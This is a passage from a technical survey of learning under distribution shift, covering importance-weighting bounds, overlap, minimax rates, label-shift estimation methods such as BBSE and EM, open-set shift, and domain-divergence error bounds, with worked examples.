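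### A learning bound based on the second moment

The effective sample size concerns a single fixed predictor. To choose among many, a learner needs a bound that holds for all of them at once. Cortes and colleagues prove one that requires only a finite second moment of w. For a loss between 0 and 1 and n source examples, with probability at least 1 − η, every h in H satisfies

R_Q(h) ≤ weighted empirical risk of h + 2^(5/4) · √E_P[w²] · [ (V ln(2en/V) + ln(4/η))/n ]^(3/8),

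where V is the pseudo-dimension of the losses, which for two-way classification is the VC dimension of H. The theorem assumes that the analyst knows w.

For linear classifiers in 1,000 dimensions at 95% confidence, the last term falls below 0.1 at about 60 million examples if there is no shift. With the shift in the running example, it takes about 80 trillion. Slack in the proof accounts for only part of these numbers. For bounded weights, Cortes and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, the largest gap between weighted and true risk is at least √((E_P[w²] − 1)/(4n)) with some fixed positive probability.

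For Gaussians, the second moment of the weights is finite only if the source's standard deviation is more than about 0.71 times the target's. Cortes and colleagues tested ratios above and below this limit on mixtures of Gaussians in two dimensions. Weighting worked well at a ratio of 0.75, but at 0.3 the error was still close to 50% with 5,000 examples, because the few source points far from the centre had very large weights.

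### Why overlap becomes a strong assumption

Many guarantees avoid these difficulties by assuming *overlap*, which means that w(x) lies between two positive limits. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) shows how much this assumption rules out when there are many coordinates. The paper studies treatment effects, so its two groups are treated and untreated people instead of source and target. Strict overlap with bound η means that, given their recorded characteristics, each person has a probability of at least η of being in each group. For η = 0.1 and groups of equal size, w must lie between 1/9 and 9.

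These limits also restrict how far apart the means can be. For any direction u of length 1, the difference in means along u is

u·(μ_Q − μ_P) = E_P[(w − 1)(u·x − u·μ_P)] ≤ √Var(w) · √Var(u·x),

by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. A variable with mean 1 that stays between 1/9 and 9 has variance at most (1 − 1/9)(9 − 1) = 7.11. If the coordinates are independent with variance 1, then Var(u·x) = 1 in every direction, and the means can be at most √7.11 = 2.67 apart. This limit applies to the whole vector, whatever its dimension. Spread over 10,000 coordinates, it allows an average difference of at most 2.67/√10,000, or about 0.027 standard deviations.

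In the running example the means are 3.16 apart, which exceeds the limit. Overlap with bound η also means that no classifier can tell the two groups apart with accuracy above 1 − η, which is 90% here. But someone who knows δ can reach 94%. No η would work, because the density ratio of two different Gaussians always comes arbitrarily close to zero, grows without limit, or both.

If the coordinates are correlated, so that a few underlying factors account for most of the variance, Var(u·x) can grow with the number of coordinates, and so can the distance between the means. Overlap can also hold in high dimensions if w depends only on a short summary of x and the two groups overlap in that summary. In the running example, w depends only on the summary δ·x, but the groups lie 3.16 standard deviations apart along δ.

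Dropping features makes overlap easier to achieve, but it can also invalidate the covariate-shift assumption. D'Amour and colleagues point out that researchers collect many characteristics to avoid missing anything relevant. English proficiency was one such characteristic in the census data. However, each added characteristic can also make the two groups easier to tell apart.

### The best possible rates

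Minimax theory asks how small an error any method can guarantee in the worst case, and how quickly this error shrinks with more data.

If w never exceeds B, weighting is unnecessary for a large family of problems. An estimate's squared error on the target is at most B times its squared error on the source, because E_Q[g²] = E_P[w g²] ≤ B E_P[g²] for any function g. *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression* (Ma, Pathak and Wainwright, 2022) studies kernel ridge regression, which fits a smooth function by least squares with a penalty on roughness. For models with D free coefficients and noise variance σ², unweighted ridge regression has a squared error on the target of order σ²BD/n, up to a logarithmic factor, and no method can do better in the worst case. However, the roughness penalty usually has to shrink as B grows, and ordinary least squares with a fixed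 limit on roughness can fail completely on problems where ridge regression converges.

If w is unbounded but E_P[w²] ≤ V², Ma and colleagues weight the data and cap the weights at √(nV²). The squared error is then of order σ²V²D/n up to logarithmic factors, so the effective sample size is n/V². *Towards a Unified Analysis of Kernel-based Methods Under Covariate Shift* (2023) similarly concludes that the unweighted estimator still converges but is no longer optimal, whereas the weighted one is nearly optimal.

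Density ratios are no help when the target occupies a thin slice of the source, such as one person's handwriting within a large image collection. The slice may have probability zero under the source, and then w does not exist. But source examples near the slice are still informative if the rule changes smoothly. Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, therefore compare the probabilities of small balls. Let B(x, r) be the ball of radius r around x, and let Δ be the diameter of the input space. The *transfer exponent* is the smallest γ for which some constant C > 0 satisfies

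P(B(x, r)) ≥ C · (r/Δ)^γ · Q(B(x, r))

for practically every target input x and every r up to Δ. A large γ means that source inputs become scarce close to target inputs.

| Source and target | Density ratio | γ |
|---|---|---|
| w never exceeds a constant | bounded | 0 |
| Source density proportional to \|x\|^a on [−1, 1], uniform target | infinite at 0 | a |
| Source fills a D-dimensional cube, target a d-dimensional sheet inside it | does not exist | D − d |
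| Source and target of the previous row swapped | does not exist | ∞ |
| Gaussians that lie far enough apart | unbounded | ∞ |

Suppose the target is a two-dimensional sheet inside a ten-dimensional source, so γ = 8, and the probability of each label changes at most in proportion to distance. By Kpotufe and Martinet's formula, n source labels are worth about n^(1/3) target labels, ignoring constants, so a million source labels are worth about a hundred target labels. Knowing both input distributions exactly would not improve this rate, so neither would more unlabelled data. Kpotufe and Martinet also give a method that requests a target label only where labelled neighbours are scarce. It achieves nearly the best rate without knowing γ, and with high probability requests no labels when the source sample is large enough.

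Wang, Deb and Mukherjee (2025), in *Phase Transition in Nonparametric Minimax Rates for Covariate Shifts on Approximate Manifolds*, extend this to regression with target inputs that lie near a sheet but not exactly on it. For a function with smoothness β, roughly the number of derivatives it has, the effective number of target labels is

n_P^((2β+d)/(2β+D)) + n_Q,

where n_P and n_Q are the numbers of source and target labels, D is the dimension of the source and d that of the sheet. With β = 1, a million source labels are again worth 100 target labels, but with β = 10 they are worth about 25,000. If there are also 10,000 target labels and β = 1, the formula holds as long as target inputs stay within a distance of order 0.1 from the sheet. Further away, the rate depends on the distance.

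The target's low dimension helps little without target labels. With only source labels, the squared error shrinks like n_P^(−2β/(2β+D)), the usual rate for learning the function on the whole D-dimensional cube.

Pathak, Ma and Wainwright proposed a finer measure in a separate paper in 2022. They average over the target instead of requiring a bound at every point:

ρ_h(P, Q) = E_Q[1/P(B(X, h))].

ρ_h is the average number of source inputs that must be drawn before one lands within distance h of a given target input. *Covariate shift in nonparametric regression with Markovian design* (2023) uses a similar measure for source inputs that depend on one another. In the running example, ρ_h is well over 10⁵⁰ even when h = 31.6, the typical distance of a source input from the origin. It would be about as large without the shift, so methods that rely on nearby examples cannot work in this example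 with or without it.

Transfer exponents become infinite when inputs are unbounded. Zamolodtchikov (2026), in *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift*, replaces them with the *transfer function* E_Q[p(X)^(−γ)], which is larger when more target inputs fall where source data is sparse. Let γ* be the value of γ below which this function stays finite. For a regression function of smoothness β ≤ 1 in d dimensions, the squared error from n source samples alone shrinks like n^(−γ*) or n^(−2β/(2β+d)), whichever is slower.

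For example, suppose source and target inputs are exponentially distributed, and the source density falls off twice as fast as the target's. The second moment of w is then infinite, so Cortes and colleagues' bound does not apply, but γ* = ½. With β = 1, the error shrinks like n^(−1/2) instead of the usual n^(−2/3). Ignoring constants and logarithms, a million source labels give an error of 0.001, and 10,000 target labels give 0.002. Using both gives about 0.0005, because each sample helps where the other is sparse. The theory excludes Gaussians because their density changes too quickly far from the centre.

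Estimating a fixed model's risk is easier than learning a whole function. Viel (2026), in *Nearest-neighbour matching on unbounded supports and covariate shift transfer*, assigns each target input the loss of its nearest labelled source input and averages the results. The method needs no estimate of w, although its guarantee requires a finite second moment. The guarantee's conditions allow Gaussians, but part of the bound on the squared error shrinks only like n^(−2/d) for d above 2. In 1,000 dimensions, halving that part takes about 10¹⁵⁰ times as much data. If the data have low intrinsic dimension, that dimension replaces d in the rate.

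### When weighting is needless or has no effect

A model is *correctly specified* if some choice of its parameters gives the true rule. Those parameters are best for every input distribution, so unweighted training on the source converges to the right model for the target as well. For a broad class of such models, Ge and colleagues (2023) prove the stronger result that maximum likelihood on source data alone is optimal up to a constant factor, even when the density ratio is unbounded. In the running example, weighting would discard nearly all the data even though the linear model is correctly specified.

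Weighting helps when the model is misspecified. Suppose we fit a straight line to y = x², with source inputs drawn from N(0, 1) and target inputs from N(1, 1). The best line for the source is y = 1, which has a mean squared error of 7 on the target. The best line for the target is y = 2x, with an error of 2. Weighted training finds the second line, but since E_P[w²] = e, it needs roughly 2.7 times as much data. Weighting is most useful when the model is too simple and the shift is small enough that most of the data still have significant weight.

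In simulations by Xu and colleagues, an unweighted estimator trained on source data could outperform weighted ones even when the weights were exactly right. Flexible models come close to being correctly specified, which may explain this result.

Reweighting the training data often has no lasting effect on a large neural network's predictions. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that the weights changed a network's predictions early in training but the effect faded as training continued. Penalising large parameters or using batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values, restored some of the effect. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not.

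Reweighting the training examples can leave the final model unchanged. Suppose we train a linear model with more coefficients than examples, using squared loss and gradient descent starting from zero. Each step adds a combination of the training inputs to the coefficients. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one such combination fits every label exactly, and training converges to it whatever positive weights we use, because the weights affect only the path to that solution.

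With the usual classification loss, the penalty for a confidently correct prediction is about exp(−m), where m is the margin by which the right class wins. A weight of 10 changes this to exp(−(m − 2.3)), which is equivalent to reducing the margin by 2.3. As training continues and the margins grow without limit, this fixed shift becomes negligible. In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) therefore attribute the fading effect of weights to the loss function, not the size of the network. If the penalty falls like 1/m instead, a weight of 10 is equivalent to dividing the margin by 10, which still matters when margins are large. They found that losses of this kind restored the effect of weighting in overparameterised models.

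### Prediction intervals with weights

*Conformal prediction* puts an interval around each prediction using n labelled examples that the model has not trained on. It makes the interval just wide enough to cover slightly more than 95% of the errors |yᵢ − f(xᵢ)| on these examples. If the next example comes from the same distribution, the interval contains its label with probability at least 95%, however poor the model is.

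*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) extends this guarantee to the target by weighting the errors. For a new input x, the error on example i gets the share w(xᵢ)/(Σⱼ w(xⱼ) + w(x)). The new input's share, w(x)/(Σⱼ w(xⱼ) + w(x)), is assigned to an infinite error because its label is unknown. The interval has to cover errors whose shares add up to at least 95%, so no finite interval is wide enough if the new input's share is more than 5%.

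In the running example, this happens for about two thirds of target inputs with 1,000 labelled source examples, and still for about a quarter with 22,000. If the linear model has learned β exactly, its errors have the same distribution in source and target, so the ordinary unweighted intervals would be valid.

The guarantee also assumes that the weights are correct. If the estimated weights ŵ average 1 over the source, the intervals are valid for a target with density ŵ(x)p(x), but coverage on the real target can be lower by up to ½E_P|ŵ − w|. With δ estimated from 10,000 target inputs as before, this bound is about 13 percentage points, so the guaranteed coverage drops from 95% to about 82%.

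## Correcting for a change in class frequencies

Importance weighting fails in the running example because the density ratio depends on 1,000 coordinates and has no upper bound. Under label shift, only the class frequencies change, so a problem with k classes has k unknowns, regardless of how many coordinates the input has. Each source example (x, y) gets the weight w(y) = Q(y)/P(y), which cannot exceed 1/P(y).

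To see how much this helps, suppose the running example's two Gaussians describe two classes instead of two domains. Inputs follow N(0, I) for healthy patients and N(δ, I) for sick ones. Half the source patients are sick, compared with 10% of the target patients. The weights are therefore 0.2 for sick patients and 1.8 for healthy ones. Their average square over the source is 1.64, so 1,000 weighted source examples carry about as much information as 610 unweighted ones. When the same Gaussians were the source and target distributions, 22,000 weighted examples carried only about as much information as one unweighted example.

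### Recovering the frequencies from predictions

The target data has no labels, so the analyst has to estimate the weights. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) does this with *black-box shift estimation* (BBSE), which needs only the predictions of some classifier f.

Let ŷ = f(x) be the predicted class. The prediction depends only on x, and P(x|y) is the same in source and target, so the classifier confuses the classes at the same rates in both. Adding up over the true classes gives

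Q(ŷ = i) = Σⱼ P(ŷ = i | y = j) Q(y = j).

The left side is the share of target inputs that f assigns to class i, which the analyst can count. The conditional probabilities form the *confusion matrix*, which the analyst can estimate from held-out source data. This gives k linear equations in k unknown class frequencies, and inverting the matrix solves them.

With two classes, one equation gives the target class frequencies. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones, and it flags 27% of target patients. If a share π of target patients is sick, then 0.27 = 0.9π + 0.2(1 − π), so π = 0.07/0.7 = 10%, and most of the flagged patients are healthy.

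The correction can also raise the estimate. Lipton and colleagues imagine a pneumonia model that was trained when 0.1% of patients had the disease and that flags 5% of patients in January. If the model catches 60% of cases and wrongly flags 0.04% of other patients, it would have flagged 0.1% of patients in the training period, which matches the true rate. With the same error rates, flagging 5% in January implies that about 8.3% of patients have pneumonia.

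Once the weights are known, there is no need to retrain the classifier. If its probabilities p(y|x) are correct for the source, the correct ones for the target are

q(y|x) = w(y) p(y|x) / Σⱼ w(j) p(j|x).

In the influenza example, fever can serve as the classifier, since it occurs in 90% of patients with flu and 10% of others. When 26% of January patients have a fever, BBSE estimates that (0.26 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 20% have flu. The formula then raises a feverish patient's probability of flu from 8% in July to 69% in January. Adjusting the outputs also avoids relying on importance weights, which lose their effect when a large network trains for a long time.

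### How accurate the estimate is

In the two-class example, the flagged share among 1,000 target patients has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. To estimate the prevalence, we divide by the gap between the true-positive and false-positive rates, which is 0.7, so the standard error rises to 2.0 points. With a classifier that flags 55% of sick patients and 45% of healthy ones, the gap is 0.1 and the standard error is about 16 points. A small gap magnifies errors in the confusion matrix in the same way, a weakness that *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) also points out.

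Dimension matters only because it makes a useful classifier harder to train, and a mediocre one is often enough. For the two Gaussians, a classifier trained on 25 inputs from each class is right about 70% of the time. If its error rates are known, 1,000 target inputs are enough to estimate the prevalence with a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The best possible classifier, which is right 94% of the time, would reduce this to 1.3 points.

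Lipton and colleagues prove a general bound. Let J be the matrix of joint probabilities P(ŷ = i, y = j) and σ its smallest singular value, so that inverting J can multiply an error by up to 1/σ. With n labelled source examples for estimating J and m target inputs, and provided n > 80 ln(n)/σ², the estimated weights satisfy with high probability

‖ŵ − w‖² ≤ (C/σ²) · [ ‖w‖² ln(n)/n + k ln(m)/m ],

where C is a constant. If the classifier cannot distinguish some of the classes at all, σ is 0 and the method fails.

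The number of classes k appears in the bound directly and also through σ, which is at most the frequency of the rarest source class. With a perfect classifier and k equally common source classes, σ = 1/k, so the second term grows as k³. For moderate shifts, the squared error in the target class frequencies grows only in proportion to k, because each frequency is its weight times 1/k.

The bound is very loose. In the two-class example with equally common source classes, σ is 0.35. With a million inputs from each domain and the constant of 80 from the proof, the bound on the error in the weights is 0.22, while the typical error is about 0.003. For the pneumonia model, σ is at most 0.001, and the bound applies only with at least about 1.7 billion labelled examples. Lipton and colleagues recommend collecting equal numbers of examples from each class where possible, since BBSE can correct for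 the true frequencies later.

### Maximum likelihood

BBSE treats a prediction made with 51% confidence the same as one made with 99% confidence. An older method uses the predicted probabilities. It chooses the weights w(y) that make the target inputs most likely, by maximising the average of log Σ_y w(y) p(y|x) over the target sample.

Saerens and colleagues showed in 2002 how to do this by *expectation-maximisation* (EM), and *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) sets out the steps:

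1. Start with the source class frequencies as the estimate for the target.
2. Adjust every target input's class probabilities to the current estimate, using the formula for q(y|x) above.
3. Average the adjusted probabilities over the target sample to get a new estimate, and return to step 2 until the estimate settles.

In the influenza example, the estimated share of patients with flu starts at July's 1%, rises to 2.2%, 4.6% and 8.3% in the first three rounds, and approaches 20%.

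EM can give a wrong estimate where BBSE does not, because it assumes the classifier's probabilities are correct. Suppose a two-class classifier is right 84% of the time in each class but always gives its prediction a probability of 95%. The source classes are equally common, and 90% of the target belongs to the first class. The classifier then assigns 77.2% of target inputs to that class. EM, which maximises the likelihood, estimates the first class's share as (0.772 − 0.05)/0.9, or about 80%, and more data would not correct the error. BBSE uses the measured accuracy of 84% and gets 90%.

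*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) analyses a similar pair of classes. It also proves that, in general, maximum likelihood converges to the true weights if the classifier is calibrated on the source and the confusion matrix built from its probabilities is invertible. Calibrated means that among inputs given the same class probabilities by the classifier, the classes occur in those proportions. One part of the error shrinks like 1/√m as the number of target inputs, m, grows. The other part is proportional to the miscalibration and does not shrink with more target inputs.

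Garg and colleagues also explain why maximum likelihood usually outperforms BBSE after calibration. A confusion matrix is a crude form of calibration that replaces each input's probabilities with the average for its predicted class. Given only this information, maximum likelihood did about as well as BBSE. With finer calibration, its mean squared error on simulated data, handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 was 2 to 10 times lower. They calibrated by rescaling the network's confidence and adding an adjustment for each class. Rescaling alone can leave the average prediction different from the true class frequencies even without a shift.

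Calibration cannot make up for a poor classifier. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that the original EM paper assumed the classifier's probabilities were reasonably accurate on the target, a condition that later work rarely mentions.

### When the classes themselves change

Label shift is most plausible when the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. But if an unrecorded variable affects both, neither label shift nor covariate shift holds exactly.

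A small change in P(x|y) can cause a large error. Suppose a new scanner raises the false-positive rate in the two-class example from 20% to 25%, while 10% of patients are still sick. The classifier now flags 0.09 + 0.225 = 31.5% of patients, and BBSE estimates a prevalence of 0.115/0.7 = 16%. With the weaker classifier, the same five-point rise would add 45 percentage points to the estimate. A larger target sample would reduce the variance of these estimates but not their bias.

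The London mammography data show how badly this could go. The system recalled 6.3% of women imaged on the older Hologic model. If we use those women as the source, and assume that 1.7% of them had cancer and that the system caught 54% of those cancers, its false-positive rate was about 5.5%. From the 11.3% recall rate at the first London service, BBSE would then estimate that about 12% of women there had cancer, roughly seven times the rate in the source.

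Counts of predicted classes usually cannot reveal such an error, because k equations in k unknowns nearly always have a solution. An exception is when the solution is impossible. For example, if the two-class classifier flagged 15% of target patients, the estimated prevalence would be −7%. Lipton and colleagues set negative weights to zero before retraining. But with 1,000 patients, an estimate this low is very unlikely to be due to chance, so it suggests that label shift does not hold.

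They also propose a more general check: reweight the source inputs by the estimated weights and compare them with the target inputs using a kernel, as in MMD. Under label shift, any remaining difference should be no larger than sampling error. However, some departures from label shift are undetectable from the inputs alone. If 5% of healthy patients began to produce images exactly like those of sick patients, the target inputs would have the same distribution as if prevalence had risen from 10% to 14.5%.

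Target labels can settle such cases. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) offers a way to test a proposed correction without fixing the sample size in advance, though it still recommends methods like BBSE for estimating the shift.

### Evidence from relaxed label shift

In *RLSbench*, Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when class frequencies change a lot and P(x|y) changes somewhat. They call this *relaxed label shift* and give the COVID-19 pandemic as an example, since treatments, patients' ages and the virus changed along with the number of cases. The benchmark uses 14 datasets of images, text and tables, with natural changes such as new hospitals or later years. The team then artificially changed the target's class frequencies to different degrees, producing 560 source-target pairs.

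They trained more than 30,000 models to compare 13 popular adaptation methods. Some methods make features similar across domains, some train on the model's own predicted labels, and others adjust a few parameters on target data. Most beat ordinary source training when class frequencies changed little, but nearly all those tested on images did worse than ordinary training when the changes were severe. Aligning features can do harm even when P(x|y) stays the same. In a physics problem where only the spectrum of particle energies differed, *Safe Domain Adaptation for Physics* (2026) found that the unadapted model was already about as accurate as it could be and that alignment made it worse.

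Garg and colleagues found that two simple corrections helped. During training, they sampled equally from each class, using predicted labels for the target data. After training, they estimated the target's class frequencies with label-shift methods and used the estimates to adjust the classifier's outputs. The corrections often added 2 to 10 percentage points of accuracy when class frequencies changed a lot, and changed it by less than half a point when they stayed the same. Domain adaptation methods with both corrections did best on images and tabular data. On text, ordinary training on source data with adjusted outputs worked best.

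These results support using label-shift corrections when the assumption holds only roughly, but they offer no guarantee. The team could not measure how much P(x|y) had changed in each dataset, and found that the accuracy of the frequency estimates depended on the kind of change. Adjusting the outputs with the true frequencies would have worked even better than using the estimates.

### Classes that the source never contained

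All these methods assume that every target class also occurs in the source. If a new disease appears, BBSE will distribute the patients who have it among the known diseases.

*Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* (Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) allows one new class in the target data while P(x|y) stays the same for the known classes. Even unlimited data may not determine the class frequencies. They can be determined if each known class has some inputs that no other class produces. Suppose 30% of flu patients and 50% of patients with colds have a marker unique to their illness. If 6% of target patients have the flu marker and 25% have the cold marker, then 20% have flu, 50% have colds, and the other 30% must have something new. The frequencies can also be determined if the new class never overlaps with the known classes and the known classes' input distributions are linearly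 independent.

Estimating each known class separately lets errors accumulate, so the team's method, PULSE, first estimates the relative frequencies of the known classes. It then resamples the source to match those frequencies and looks for target examples that the resampled source does not account for. On seven datasets with simulated shifts, PULSE improved target accuracy by 10–25% over earlier methods for handling new classes.

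In *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift*, Chaudhari, Wald and Saria (2025) also let the known classes change. Unique markers are then no longer enough, because a known class might move to a region that the source never covered, where nothing would distinguish it from a new class. Chaudhari et al. prove that in some such cases no algorithm does better than chance, even though a perfect classifier exists. They therefore assume that the new class never overlaps with the known ones and that every target input from a known class could also have occurred in the source.

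To find inputs from a new class, the team's method, CoLOR, looks for a detector that flags as many target inputs as possible while flagging fewer than 1% of source inputs. A more obvious approach is to train a classifier to separate source from target and treat the most target-like inputs as new, but familiar inputs that have become more common also look target-like. In a simplified linear model with more parameters than examples, the team proves that this approach can have an AUROC below 0.5 while CoLOR's is above 0.9. The conditions for this result include a new class that makes up only a small share of the target.

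They tested the methods on photographs of places. The known classes were indoor scenes, and the new class was a type of outdoor scene that made up about 7% of the target. They changed the known classes by varying the mix of subtypes within each. The table gives AUROC and average precision. Average precision is the share of flagged inputs that are really new, averaged over all levels of recall, so guessing would score about 0.07.

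| Method | AUROC, known classes unchanged | AUROC, changed | Average precision, unchanged | Average precision, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-against-target classifier | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| PULSE | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| CoLOR | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

CoLOR's lead was much smaller on the other two datasets. Its AUROC was 0.77 on small photographs and 0.79 on product reviews, while the best alternative reached 0.76 on each. CoLOR's assumptions also exclude a common medical case. If a hospital replaces its scanner, images of familiar diseases may look unlike anything in the source data, and the detector could flag them as a new disease.

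## Bounding target error by the distance between domains

The corrections for covariate shift and label shift each assume that one part of the distribution stays the same. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) proved a bound on target error that needs neither assumption. The bound adds two terms to the source error, which measure how far the inputs have shifted and how well the best single predictor can do in both domains.

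### The theorem and its proof

For two-way classification, let dis_P(h, h′) be the probability that the predictors h and h′ disagree on a source input, and dis_Q(h, h′) the probability that they disagree on a target input. The *HΔH-divergence* is

d(P, Q) = 2 · sup |dis_P(h, h′) − dis_Q(h, h′)|,

where the supremum (the least upper bound) is over all pairs of predictors in the hypothesis class H. It lies between 0 and 2. Some papers leave out the factor 2 in the definition, and then the ½ disappears from the bound. We keep the factor throughout.

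Let h* be the predictor in H with the smallest sum of source and target error. That sum is the *joint error*, λ = R_P(h*) + R_Q(h*). Every h in H then satisfies

R_Q(h) ≤ R_P(h) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ.

The proof takes three steps:

1. If h is wrong about a target input, then either h* is also wrong or the two disagree. So R_Q(h) ≤ R_Q(h*) + dis_Q(h, h*).
2. Both predictors belong to H, so by the definition of the divergence dis_Q(h, h*) ≤ dis_P(h, h*) + ½ d(P, Q).
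3. On a source input, h and h* can disagree only if one of them is wrong, so dis_P(h, h*) ≤ R_P(h) + R_P(h*).

Substituting each line into the one before gives R_Q(h*) + R_P(h*) + R_P(h) + ½ d(P, Q), and the first two terms are λ.

A simpler bound would replace the divergence with the largest difference between P and Q over all sets of inputs, but no one can estimate that quantity from samples without further assumptions. In the earlier example, where P is uniform over all strings of 100 bits and Q over a random half of them, the largest difference is ½, but detecting it takes about 10¹⁵ strings. The theorem's divergence includes only differences that can affect how often predictors in H disagree. If H contains only linear classifiers, half the divergence in this example is almost certainly below 10⁻¹², because no pair of linear classifiers disagrees on a set that resembles a random half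 of the strings.

With m unlabelled inputs from each domain, we can replace the true divergence with the divergence between the samples, d̂. With probability at least 1 − η, every h in H then satisfies

R_Q(h) ≤ R_P(h) + ½ d̂ + 4 √[ (2V ln(2m) + ln(2/η))/m ] + λ,

where V is the VC dimension of H. For linear classifiers in 1,000 dimensions at 95% confidence, the square-root term is 5.6 with 10,000 inputs from each domain and 0.68 with a million. It falls below 0.1 at about 60 million. Small samples also inflate d̂ itself. In 1,000 dimensions, a linear classifier can separate any 500 source inputs from any 500 target inputs in general position, so d̂ is 2 even if the two distributions are the same.

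### The bound in the running example

In the running example, the best linear classifier for telling source inputs from target inputs predicts "target" when δ·x > 5. This happens for 94.3% of target inputs and 5.7% of source inputs, a difference of 0.886. The classifier disagrees with the constant predictor "source" exactly where it predicts "target", so half the divergence is at least 0.886. It is exactly 0.886, because no set of inputs differs more in probability between P and Q.

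Suppose the correct label is 1 when β·x > 0 in both domains, and a linear classifier has learned this rule exactly. Then λ and the classifier's target error are both 0, but the bound on that error is 88.6%.

The bound can equal the target error, so a more careful proof could not give a smaller bound from the same quantities. Suppose the correct label is always 0 and h predicts 1 when δ·x > 5. Then h is wrong about 5.7% of source inputs and 94.3% of target inputs, and λ is 0. The bound is 0.057 + 0.886 + 0 = 0.943, which is the target error. The theorem adds the same amount to the source error of every classifier in H, so that amount must be large enough to cover a classifier like h, whose mistakes lie where the target inputs have moved. A learner with plenty of labelled source data would reject h, since always predicting 0 makes no mistakes.

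Small shifts add up across coordinates. If every mean moves by a tenth of a standard deviation, half the divergence is 0.38 in 100 dimensions, 0.89 in 1,000 and almost 1 in 10,000.

### What can be measured

Of the three terms in the bound, only the source error is easy to measure, using held-out labelled data.

Estimating the divergence requires only unlabelled inputs. *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2006), which presents an earlier version of the theory, connects the divergence to the classifier two-sample test. If a linear domain classifier has accuracy a, half the HΔH-divergence for linear classifiers is at least 2a − 1, as in the running example. Finding the exact divergence requires searching over pairs of predictors.

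Even for single predictors, finding the best one may be infeasible. Approximating the lowest error of any linear classifier on arbitrary data is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. In practice people train a domain classifier with a smooth loss and estimate the divergence from its accuracy. A better classifier may exist, so this can underestimate the divergence, and the resulting bound may be lower than the true error. A later section describes learners whose guarantees use quantities that are easier to compute.

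The 2006 paper applied such a classifier to part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, verb and so on. The tagger was trained on financial news and tested on biomedical abstracts. With all 3 million original features, the estimated divergence was 1.796 out of a possible 2, which corresponds to a domain classifier that is right about 95% of the time. The theorem covers only two-way labels, but the equivalent bound for the tagger's error on the abstracts would be at least 90%, far above the actual 25.3%. Choosing features that make the domains harder to tell apart reduces the divergence, as a later section explains.

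The joint error λ depends on target labels, so we cannot estimate it from unlabelled data alone. In the running example with β perpendicular to δ, reversing the rule in the target raises λ from 0 to about 0.71 without changing any input. λ stays below 1 because a tilted boundary can partly match the original rule where most source inputs lie and the reversed rule where most target inputs lie.

Choosing H involves a compromise between these terms. Adding predictors can reduce λ, since one of them may do well in both domains, but it can only increase the divergence. For example, if H contains a constant predictor and a neural network that recognises which scanner produced a mammogram, half the divergence between two scanners is close to 1, even if the choice of scanner makes no difference to the diagnosis.

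A few target labels reduce the influence of both terms. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues analyse learners that minimise α times the target error plus 1 − α times the source error. For every h in H, this weighted sum differs from the target error by at most (1 − α)(½ d(P, Q) + λ). With α = 0.9 and λ = 0, the running example's 0.886 shrinks to 0.089. But the learner then relies mostly on the small target sample, so its estimate is noisier. The best α depends on the divergence, the size of H and the two sample sizes. In a sentiment classification test, intermediate values of α did better than using one domain alone or giving every example equal weight.

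### Measuring the shift for one classifier

Several refinements change which predictors or losses the divergence uses. The *discrepancy distance*, which Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh introduced in 2009, replaces disagreement between predictors with a general loss, so it also covers regression. For two-way classification it equals half the HΔH-divergence. In the running example, suppose H contains the linear predictors whose coefficient vectors have length at most 1, and the loss is squared error. The average squared difference between two such predictors, with coefficients a and b, is ‖a − b‖² in the source and ‖a − b‖² + ((a − b)·δ)² in the target. The discrepancy distance is the largest possible gap between these averages, which is 2² × 10 = 40, even though the correct model has the same error in both domains.

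The *disparity discrepancy*, from 2019, keeps the classifier f under evaluation fixed and searches only over the second predictor:

sup over h′ in H of [ dis_Q(f, h′) − dis_P(f, h′) ].

This is enough for the proof above, which uses the divergence only for h and h*. In the running example, let f be the correct linear classifier with β perpendicular to δ. The disparity discrepancy is then about 0.29, so the bound on f's error falls from 89% to 29% (λ is 0), though its true error is 0. *Localised* versions consider only predictors with low source error, but finding all of these is difficult when the predictors are neural networks.

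Even these refined bounds contain λ or something like it. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, replace it with an assumption about the true labels. Let y* be the true labelling rule. Since a classifier's error is how often it disagrees with y*,

R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + [ dis_Q(f, y*) − dis_P(f, y*) ].

The term in brackets is the *disagreement discrepancy* between f and y*. We cannot compute it without target labels, but we can train a critic, a second classifier that agrees with f on the source and disagrees with it on the target as much as possible. If the critic's disagreement discrepancy is at least as large as that of y*, then the source error plus the critic's discrepancy is an upper bound on the target error. Sampling error adds little to this bound because f and y* do not depend on the target sample, so we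 can use Hoeffding's inequality, which has no VC dimension term.

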